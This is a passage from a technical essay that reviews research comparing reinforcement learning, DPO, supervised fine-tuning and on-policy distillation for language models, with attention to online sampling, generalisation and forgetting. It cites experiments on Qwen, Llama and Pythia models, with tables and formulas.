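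for some policy $\pi$ that the network can represent. Offline training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose implied reward best fits the comparisons. Two-stage training first picks the best-fitting reward function, which must be $r_{\hat\pi}$ because the candidates are the same. RL then finds the policy proportional to $e^{r_{\hat\pi}(x,y)}$, and that is $\hat\pi$ again. The reward model and the sampling have changed nothing.

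The proof assumes exact optimisation at every step and a reward model and policy that are equally expressive. A second version, which adds a reference model and shows that RLHF equals DPO, also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. Neither version depends on the number or variety of comparisons. Equal expressiveness is a fairly realistic assumption, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

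SPIN trains a model on its own samples without a judge, treating each example answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues also prove that a simple variant of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. The part of the update that comes from the model's own answers averages to zero, as it would if every answer received the same reward.

Training a model on its own unjudged samples can do harm. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after it was fine-tuned on its own unfiltered answers. It proposes that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's overall distribution, so the first updates move the model away from the version that wrote the data, and training is off-policy from then on.

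### The controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on summarisation, using the Pythia family of open models:

1. They fine-tuned a model on example summaries.
2. They trained one copy of it with offline DPO on human comparisons.
3. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model.
4. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the fine-tuned model, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst.
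5. They trained another copy on these pairs, with the same loss, settings and number of updates as in step 2.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's as the researchers varied the amount of comparison data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The theorem predicts neither result, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own.

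| Proposed explanation | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples are valuable in themselves | An argument from information theory, with no experiment | The reward model's labels add no new preferences |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Both methods used the same regularisation | The gap remained |
| Redundant samples still make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts | The win rate barely rose |
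| Reward models benefit more than policies from varied comparisons | Using only summaries from the fine-tuned model, labelled by GPT-4o | A round of online DPO after offline DPO still helped |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Comparing three kinds of reward model | True, but they also do better on familiar answers |

The third explanation is less odd than it sounds, because extra numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve even when the original ones already determine the solution. The fifth explanation came closest to holding up. An ordinary reward model, which scores a whole answer, predicted held-out comparisons better than one that added up token probabilities, and the reward implied by a DPO policy did worst. Given enough samples, the ranking was the same when each reward model chose the best of many new summaries. All three started from the same network and used the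 same comparisons, so something else must make whole answers easier to score.

### Judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction at every square. A few compared paths might be enough to train the judge but far too few to train the policy. Two-stage training uses the scarce human data for the easier task, then uses computation to find a policy that the judge scores highly. In effect, it searches only among policies that are best for some simple judge, while offline training searches among all policies.

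Any explanation of RL's advantage has to be compatible with the fact that reward models and policies can represent the same functions. One explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough for complicated ones. DPO can't take advantage of this because it trains the policy directly, and each token probability in a policy has to reflect the value of everything that could follow the token. Although a policy's implied reward can be computed with just a logarithm, finding the policy for a given reward requires RL.

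Several results support the idea. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better, so judging summaries seems simple. The hypothesis also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In one test of this prediction, which used two-word summaries, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added at most about 1 point. Another test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a human-written summary the answer reproduces in order. A judge would have to know the human summary to compute that score, and could then write it out. Online DPO added nothing in this test.

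The argument from learner states would also predict the two-word result. A two-word summary leaves the model almost no text of its own to continue from, so it has little chance to reach an unfamiliar state. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because its summaries were not shortened. The model still trained on its own samples but gained nothing, which suggests that sampling isn't enough without a judge that can learn the task. Both results agree with the sixth premise of the argument for the second stage, that the reward has to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

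The hypothesis predicts that offline training, given enough comparisons, should learn the policy directly and catch up with online training. The gap did not shrink as the data grew, but Swamy and colleagues reply that the necessary amount may be far beyond any dataset they had, so the prediction remains untested. They may be right, but the hypothesis is then hard to refute on this task.

The paper sets aside the usual argument about learning to recover from mistakes because that argument doesn't obviously apply to a language model that can't backtrack. This is reasonable for short summaries, but reasoning models do reconsider earlier steps, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about them.

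### Evidence that the model's own samples matter

Swamy and colleagues reject the first explanation in the table by argument alone, but Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it and reached the opposite conclusion. They used IPO, a loss related to DPO, for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges, and the policies and reward models had 770 million parameters. On four preference datasets, online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also better.

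They then saved every pair of answers from an online run, with the reward model's labels. Offline training on this data in its original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. Training on it in shuffled order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, and came close to the online result only on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

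This is strong evidence that the match between the samples and the current model matters. Both runs used the same answers and labels, so both had any benefit that comes from a reward model being easy to learn, but only the run in which each answer came from roughly the current policy did well. The information-theoretic argument shows that samples can't add information about preferences, but it doesn't address whether gradient descent can use the same information equally well in any order.

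Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written by the strong policy at the end of an online run, but it ended up only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs close to what the starting model would write helped more, even though the strong policy's answers were better. Offline training also made policies better at telling good answers from bad ones, with 60% to 70% accuracy. Online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better answers, so learning to rank a fixed set of answers evidently does not teach a model to write good answers as well as online training does.

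One of Swamy and colleagues' results fits this account. Online DPO had a large advantage over offline DPO when the offline comparisons came from a variety of models. When the comparisons consisted only of the fine-tuned model's summaries, online DPO starting from that model did roughly as well as offline DPO. This suggests that some of the original gap came from which models wrote the summaries being compared. It isn't a clean test, because the labels also changed from people's choices to those of GPT-4o, which also judged the final summaries.

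Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, credit sampling with a narrower role, which is to stop the policy from drifting into answers that the data doesn't cover. Assuming that the compared answers come from the reference model, they measure coverage by a number $C$ such that, for every prompt and answer,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C .$$

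They prove that offline methods such as DPO need this condition to hold for every possible policy, so in effect the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Online RL needs the condition to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

Suppose the reference model writes a particular page of gibberish once in a billion attempts. That page will almost certainly not appear in the comparisons, so the DPO loss can't penalize a policy for writing it half the time. Online RL computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and about half of those would be the gibberish, each with a log-ratio of about 20.

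Their remedy, HyPO, applies DPO to the fixed comparisons and a KL penalty to new, unscored samples from the model. It outperformed DPO on summarisation and general chat benchmarks. The model's own text can therefore help without a reward, provided that training compares it with something, in this case the reference model's probabilities. Swamy, who also worked on HyPO, later pointed out with colleagues that adding this penalty doesn't fully close the gap between DPO and online methods.

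### When a program checks each answer

Swamy and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to a reward model that learns from a program's right-or-wrong labels. Such a reward model again knows only what was in a fixed set of labels. In an ordinary RLVR run, though, the program checks every new answer itself. If the model is right with probability $p$, one check provides

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

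bits of information on average. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. (Strictly, the answer key and the tests already determine the verdict, but no one has worked it out for an answer that didn't exist.)

The argument that sampling is redundant therefore doesn't carry over to RLVR, at least when the alternative is training on a fixed set of graded answers. But the gains from RLVR may not come from learner states, since new answers from another model would also produce new verdicts. Sampling from the model itself has the advantage that the verdicts apply to what it currently does, but a fair test would have to give supervised training the same number of checked rollouts.

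The hypothesis about judging and producing applies more easily here. The judge needs no training data, and comparing a number with 47 is much simpler than solving a problem. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, though they did not test this.

### On-policy distillation

If states are what matter, a model should benefit from training on its own text even when the signal is a teacher's tokens. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed the method with this in mind. They treat distillation as imitation learning with an expert who can answer questions, as in DAgger. The student $\pi_S$ writes an answer, and the teacher $\pi_T$ gives its probabilities for the next token at every position:

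$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, for example with the KL divergence. Drawing $y$ from a dataset instead gives ordinary distillation, so the two versions differ only in the states they train on.

The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. All the students had already had SFT, partly because a teacher can't give useful feedback on very poor text. Compared with the usual kinds of distillation, training on the student's own text produced gains 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on grade-school maths. In maths, accuracy generally rose with the share of the student's own text once that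 share passed 25%.

This is the most direct evidence in the table that learner states matter, because neither version uses a reward. But the maths dataset had only about 5,300 worked solutions, which the students saw repeatedly, while the on-policy version generated new text throughout training. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater variety rather than from the student having written the text.

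Thinking Machines Lab turned the teacher's probabilities into a reward for each token the student writes, equal to $\log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$. In the arithmetic example, if the student writes 48, to which it gives probability 0.08 and the teacher 0.001, the reward for that token is −4.4. If the student writes 42, to which it gives 0.9 and the teacher 0.99, the reward is about +0.1. Distillation therefore locates the error in a single rollout, whereas RL with one score for the whole answer has to compare many rollouts to locate it.

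It is also much cheaper. Thinking Machines Lab cites results that the developers of Qwen3 reported for a model already trained on a teacher's text:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

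Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a teacher model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. That would take 9 times as much computation as the on-policy stage if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times if the teacher had to generate them.

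RL had often produced the teacher in these comparisons, so they don't show that rewards are unnecessary. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on maths problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same model. RL took 70 steps, while distillation took fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which is easy to pass on once a model has found it.

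### Two close comparisons

Nie compared SFT, on-policy distillation and RL on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nie used GSM8K for training and two other tests to measure whether the model kept its general abilities.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Excessive SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation, mild SFT model as teacher | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
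| On-policy distillation, excessive SFT model as teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student trained by the damaged teacher beat that teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher could still give good local guidance, although its own answers tended to go wrong, and that the student received this guidance only in states it had reached itself. But the student's scores stayed close to the untrained model's and were slightly lower on two tests, so it may have beaten its teacher mainly by changing less.

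The other rows show little benefit from training on learner states. With the mild SFT model as teacher, the student only matched it on GSM8K, and RL scored 4 points below mild SFT. The study was very small and its RL setup minimal, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that training on a model's own states doesn't automatically beat good demonstrations. The form of the teacher's signal mattered even more. Accuracy fell to 4.0% when the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities. In the successful runs, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text.

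A larger comparison favours the model's own states. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, studied models whose weights had been compressed to fewer than three bits each. After distillation on fixed text, a compressed Qwen3-0.6B could still answer short questions, but on a set of competition maths problems 70% of its answers ended in repetition, compared with 12% for the uncompressed model. On-policy training cut the compressed model's rate to 17%. This repetition is a good example of a learner-state failure because it develops from text that the fixed dataset doesn't contain.

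Both kinds of training then started from the same models and used the same prompts and number of updates. On-policy training did better in all 16 comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B at the milder compression, it reached 45.6% on the competition problems, while more distillation on fixed text reached 23.2%. Doubling or tripling the fixed-text training in maths brought essentially no further gain. But the on-policy version also received a reward for correct answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's own samples.

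### When the teacher continues the mistake

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher's predictions are good training targets in the states the student reaches. Suppose the student has written "6 × 7 = 48, and 48 + 5 =", and the teacher gives 53 a probability of 0.95. That prediction is sensible given the text, but training on it makes the student more likely to write 53. A reward for a correct final answer would not reward 53. Both methods start from the same state, so the difference here comes from the reward.

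In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student model was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and overlooked that they would melt. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. Distillation can still teach the student to avoid such an error, but it teaches the student to recover from one only if the teacher, shown the mistake, would go back and correct it.

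Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, examined what happens when most of the student's text is wrong. They distilled Qwen3-4B into a student, Qwen3-1.7B, using only 904 competition problems that the student often or always failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on grade-school maths from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a bug is unlikely to have caused the drop.

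The size of the decline is uncertain. One of the main tests had only 30 problems, and three runs of a single configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The eight configurations also shared data and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be. Wrong prefixes cannot be the whole explanation, because imitating the reference solutions also lowered accuracy, by 11.7 points in a single run. The study makes it plausible that a teacher can reinforce errors, but it does not establish how much of the decline this caused.

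*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that teachers perform worse in states the student has reached. When the teacher took over partway through a student's answer, its accuracy fell rapidly towards the student's as the student's part grew longer. Distilling on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as using all of it, while the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

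Most of the benefit came from the beginning of the answer, where the student has written little and can still avoid a mistake. This complicates the case for learner states, because the argument for the second stage would suggest that practice is especially valuable near the end, where the student's text has moved furthest from anything in the dataset. The student may still have had something to learn there, but this teacher could no longer help it.

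Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the problem reversed exposure bias, because now the teacher has to continue from text unlike its own. In their method, the student generates text until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step. The teacher then continues from the last point where the reasoning still appeared sound. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction, so it includes examples of recovery from the student's own errors. Fine-tuning on this text, with no reward for correct answers, raised reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

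## Whether the second stage generalises better and forgets less

People also often say that skills learned through RL carry over better to changed tasks than those learned through supervised fine-tuning, and that RL does less damage to what the model could already do. The six premises include neither claim, but both would follow naturally if RL mainly changes behaviour in situations the model already reaches.

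When each logit is a separate parameter, SFT pushes up the logit of an example's token by 1 minus the token's current probability. The push is 0.1 for a token the model already writes 90% of the time and 0.99 for one it writes 1% of the time, so SFT pushes hardest where the model and the example disagree. With rewards of 0 and 1, RL's expected push towards the 1% token is at most 0.01. When tasks share weights, large pushes on a new task are likely to cause forgetting, which is the loss of older abilities.

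### New rules for a familiar task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the first task, a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 = 24 works under the training rule. Under the test rule the same expression gives 33, and the model needs something like 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It gives its turns as compass points in training and as left or right in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

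The model first received some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation, and tested each version under the changed rules:

| Task under the changed rule | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
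| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right. Changing the pictures instead of the rules gave a similar result. After training on black suits, the model's score on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

The SFT scores fell well below the starting point, so the extra training must have destroyed some ability to apply the rule in the prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence about forgetting as much as about generalisation.

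The RL runs also let the model try again after a program had checked its answer. For the same training computation, RL improved the card-game score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one check and by 5.99 points with up to ten. Perhaps practice at revising wrong answers carried over to the new rule, which would support the argument for the second stage, although extra attempts also give the model more chances to be right.

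In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL needed some SFT first, although the paper's title makes SFT sound dispensable. When they ran RL on the pretrained Llama model without any SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, where the model kept applying the training rule whatever the prompt said.

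### Giving supervised training as many answers

Limozin and colleagues found faulty SFT baselines, which is one reason to question whether comparisons with RL have been fair to SFT. Another is that RL with eight rollouts per problem trains on eight answers to each, while an SFT dataset often has only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths, including science questions, planning and a set of Chinese exams. The average score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after RL.

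For SFT, they took answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model they had just trained with RL:

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

SFT therefore matched RL once it had as many answers, and scored 0.6 points higher with the best mixture. But that lead is only about as large as its standard error, and each version had only one training run. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. It is safer to conclude that SFT with the best mixture is as good as RL than that it is better.

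The larger datasets held about 138,000 answers, 71% of them wrong. Hou and colleagues included the wrong answers because RL also trains on failed attempts, and adding them improved the scores, perhaps because a wrong answer can still contain sound steps. Three passes over the correct answers alone took nearly as much computation and worked less well, so the improvement seems to come from the variety of answers. The researchers had another model label the solution methods in the data. They found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, which the trained models then used more often on two of the tests outside maths.

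The mixture that beat RL on Qwen2.5-7B took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model. With Qwen3-14B's answers alone, SFT stayed 7 points behind RL even at full scale. The successful mixture relied on what RL had already found, so the experiment is better evidence about how to teach those findings to another model than about whether RL was needed to find them. It is still evidence against the idea that good generalisation requires training on the current model's states, because the SFT data was fixed before training began.

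Some of RL's original advantage also has little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Presumably the scoring program didn't recognise the form of its answers. MMLU-Pro and a close variant account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which RL beat this model.

### Forgetting at equal skill

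A model that has learned more of a new task may forget more simply because it has changed more. To control for this, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and RL models that performed equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The RL runs had no KL penalty.

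As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on older tasks hardly moved. SFT models reached similar skill only by losing older abilities. The loss was sharpest in maths, where even small gains on the new task reduced older abilities. SFT on the science questions gave much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. The best was

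$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one and $x$ a prompt from the *new* task. A developer can therefore estimate the damage to old abilities without testing any of them. In the language models, a curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Training a language model hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy case. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT version taught the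 network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, which is correct but arbitrary.

RL again forgot less, and here the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. The size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. The researchers also constructed SFT labels that gave perfect accuracy while staying as close as possible to the network's original outputs. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL, so the reduced forgetting is not unique to RL. RL tends to find a solution close to the original network, and SFT can do the same if its examples describe one.

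The arithmetic example shows what "nearby" means. Suppose the model answers "47" 60% of the time, "The answer is 47" 20% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Keeping only its right answers gives a policy that writes the short form 75% of the time and the long form 25%. An annotator who always writes the long form would move the model to 100% long. Both policies are always right, but their KL divergences from the starting model, averaged over the new policy's answers, are

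$$\log\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.61 .$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's samples in this way gives the closest policy that is always right. Under further conditions, repeated policy-gradient updates end at the closest such policy the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem's divergence also averages over the new policy's answers, whereas the best predictor of forgetting averages over the old policy's. This difference matters little in the toy case, where the theorem's version still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

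The researchers compared four methods on the science questions to separate the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of lowering the probability of wrong answers. RL that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that lowered the probability of another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. At least on this task, the reduction in forgetting therefore came from using the model's own samples rather than from the negative examples.

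### The KL penalty or the model's own data

The KL penalty is an obvious possible explanation for any reduction in forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or a number puzzle called Countdown, then measured the average drop on the other tasks and on maths and safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

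| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

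The damage from SFT could be extreme. In a chat test, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and 0% after SFT on the same task. Nie's much smaller study found a similar pattern, with excessive SFT lowering general knowledge while RL did not.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Removing the advantage calculation slowed learning, but forgetting mostly stayed low. The remaining explanation was the source of the data, so Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot severely when they collected those answers only once, before training. When they collected new ones before each pass through the data, it reached about the same accuracy as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or no more than with RL. A developer can therefore get most of the reduction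 in forgetting from supervised updates, provided they keep collecting new answers from the model as it trains.

These results go against the common expectation that RL should be worse than SFT at keeping old abilities. As Lambert explains, SFT minimises a KL divergence averaged over the target's answers, while RL minimises one averaged over the model's own. The expectation follows from the usual view that this difference makes SFT cover everything in the target and RL settle on part of it.

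Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show when that expectation fails. If the model is a single curve, it has to move away from the old task to fit the new one, and RL loses slightly more (70% of its overlap with the old task, against 64% for SFT). If the model has one curve for each task, RL can move the new-task curve without changing the other, while SFT shifts probability away from the old task and loses 12%. A language model is presumably more like the second case. But when the new task was far enough away, RL also caused forgetting.

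### How much the KL divergence explains

Both papers credit the model's own data, but they disagree about KL divergence as an explanation. Across their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, which corresponds to explaining about 27% of the variation. They estimated KL from 100 examples and pooled tasks whose answers differ greatly in length, so this isn't directly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' 71%. Still, some individual cases are hard to explain away:

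| Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained with | KL from the starting model | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own answers, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| SFT on Llama 70B's answers, MMLU | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| GRPO, Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The failure of SFT on saved answers is also a problem for Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. A model's own correct answers are samples from the policy that, according to the theory, is closest to the starting model, so training on them should cause little forgetting. A likely explanation, close to the one Thinking Machines Lab gave for unfiltered samples, is that a few answers per prompt represent that policy poorly. This fits the smallest Llama model, which reached a KL of 39.3 after SFT on its own MMLU answers, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. But it doesn't explain why Qwen forgot a good deal after reaching a KL of only 3.0.

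KL is probably still a useful warning sign of forgetting when a developer compares runs on one task, but it seems doubtful that it predicts forgetting in general.

### Reinforcement learning after the damage

Most of these experiments use RL in place of SFT, but developers usually run RL after SFT, which may already have done some harm. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied RL after SFT in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They reused Chu and colleagues' card game, saved checkpoints of the Llama model throughout SFT, and started RL from many of them.

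Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early at checkpoint 140, then declined. The usual measurements didn't show this decline, because accuracy under the training rule kept rising and the loss on held-out examples kept falling. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it generally didn't exceed the early peak. The researchers think RL needs a reasonable balance of right and wrong answers to learn from, which these checkpoints provided by solving roughly 40% to 80% of puzzles under the training rule.

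On this account, some of what Chu and colleagues called generalisation was RL repairing damage from SFT. But the comparison favours SFT, because its peak was identified from scores under the changed rule, which a developer wouldn't have for changes nobody anticipated. The test also has only 234 puzzles. In a similar sweep with Qwen2.5-7B, RL from checkpoint 800 raised the number solved under the changed rule from 33 to 46, while RL from checkpoint 1,300 lowered it from 42 to 20.

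Jin and colleagues also tried a more ordinary recipe, with SFT on general reasoning examples followed by RL on maths. They averaged six tests of other abilities, including science, truthfulness and safety:

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Here there was no early peak above the starting model, and RL restored most of the lost performance in the larger model and about a third in the smaller one. The maths problems gave neither model practice at these tests, so RL must have changed behaviour well outside the states it sampled. This time the change was an improvement, but it still doesn't fit the simple view that RL leaves other behaviour unchanged.

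Another run contradicts that picture more directly. After 400 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B without prior SFT, the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and accuracy on GPQA, a science test, fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 12.1% to 13.3%. This is a single run. The final GPQA accuracy is also below the 25% expected from guessing, so a change in answer format may explain part of the drop. But the language-model experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, so RL's mild effect on other abilities may depend on that earlier training.
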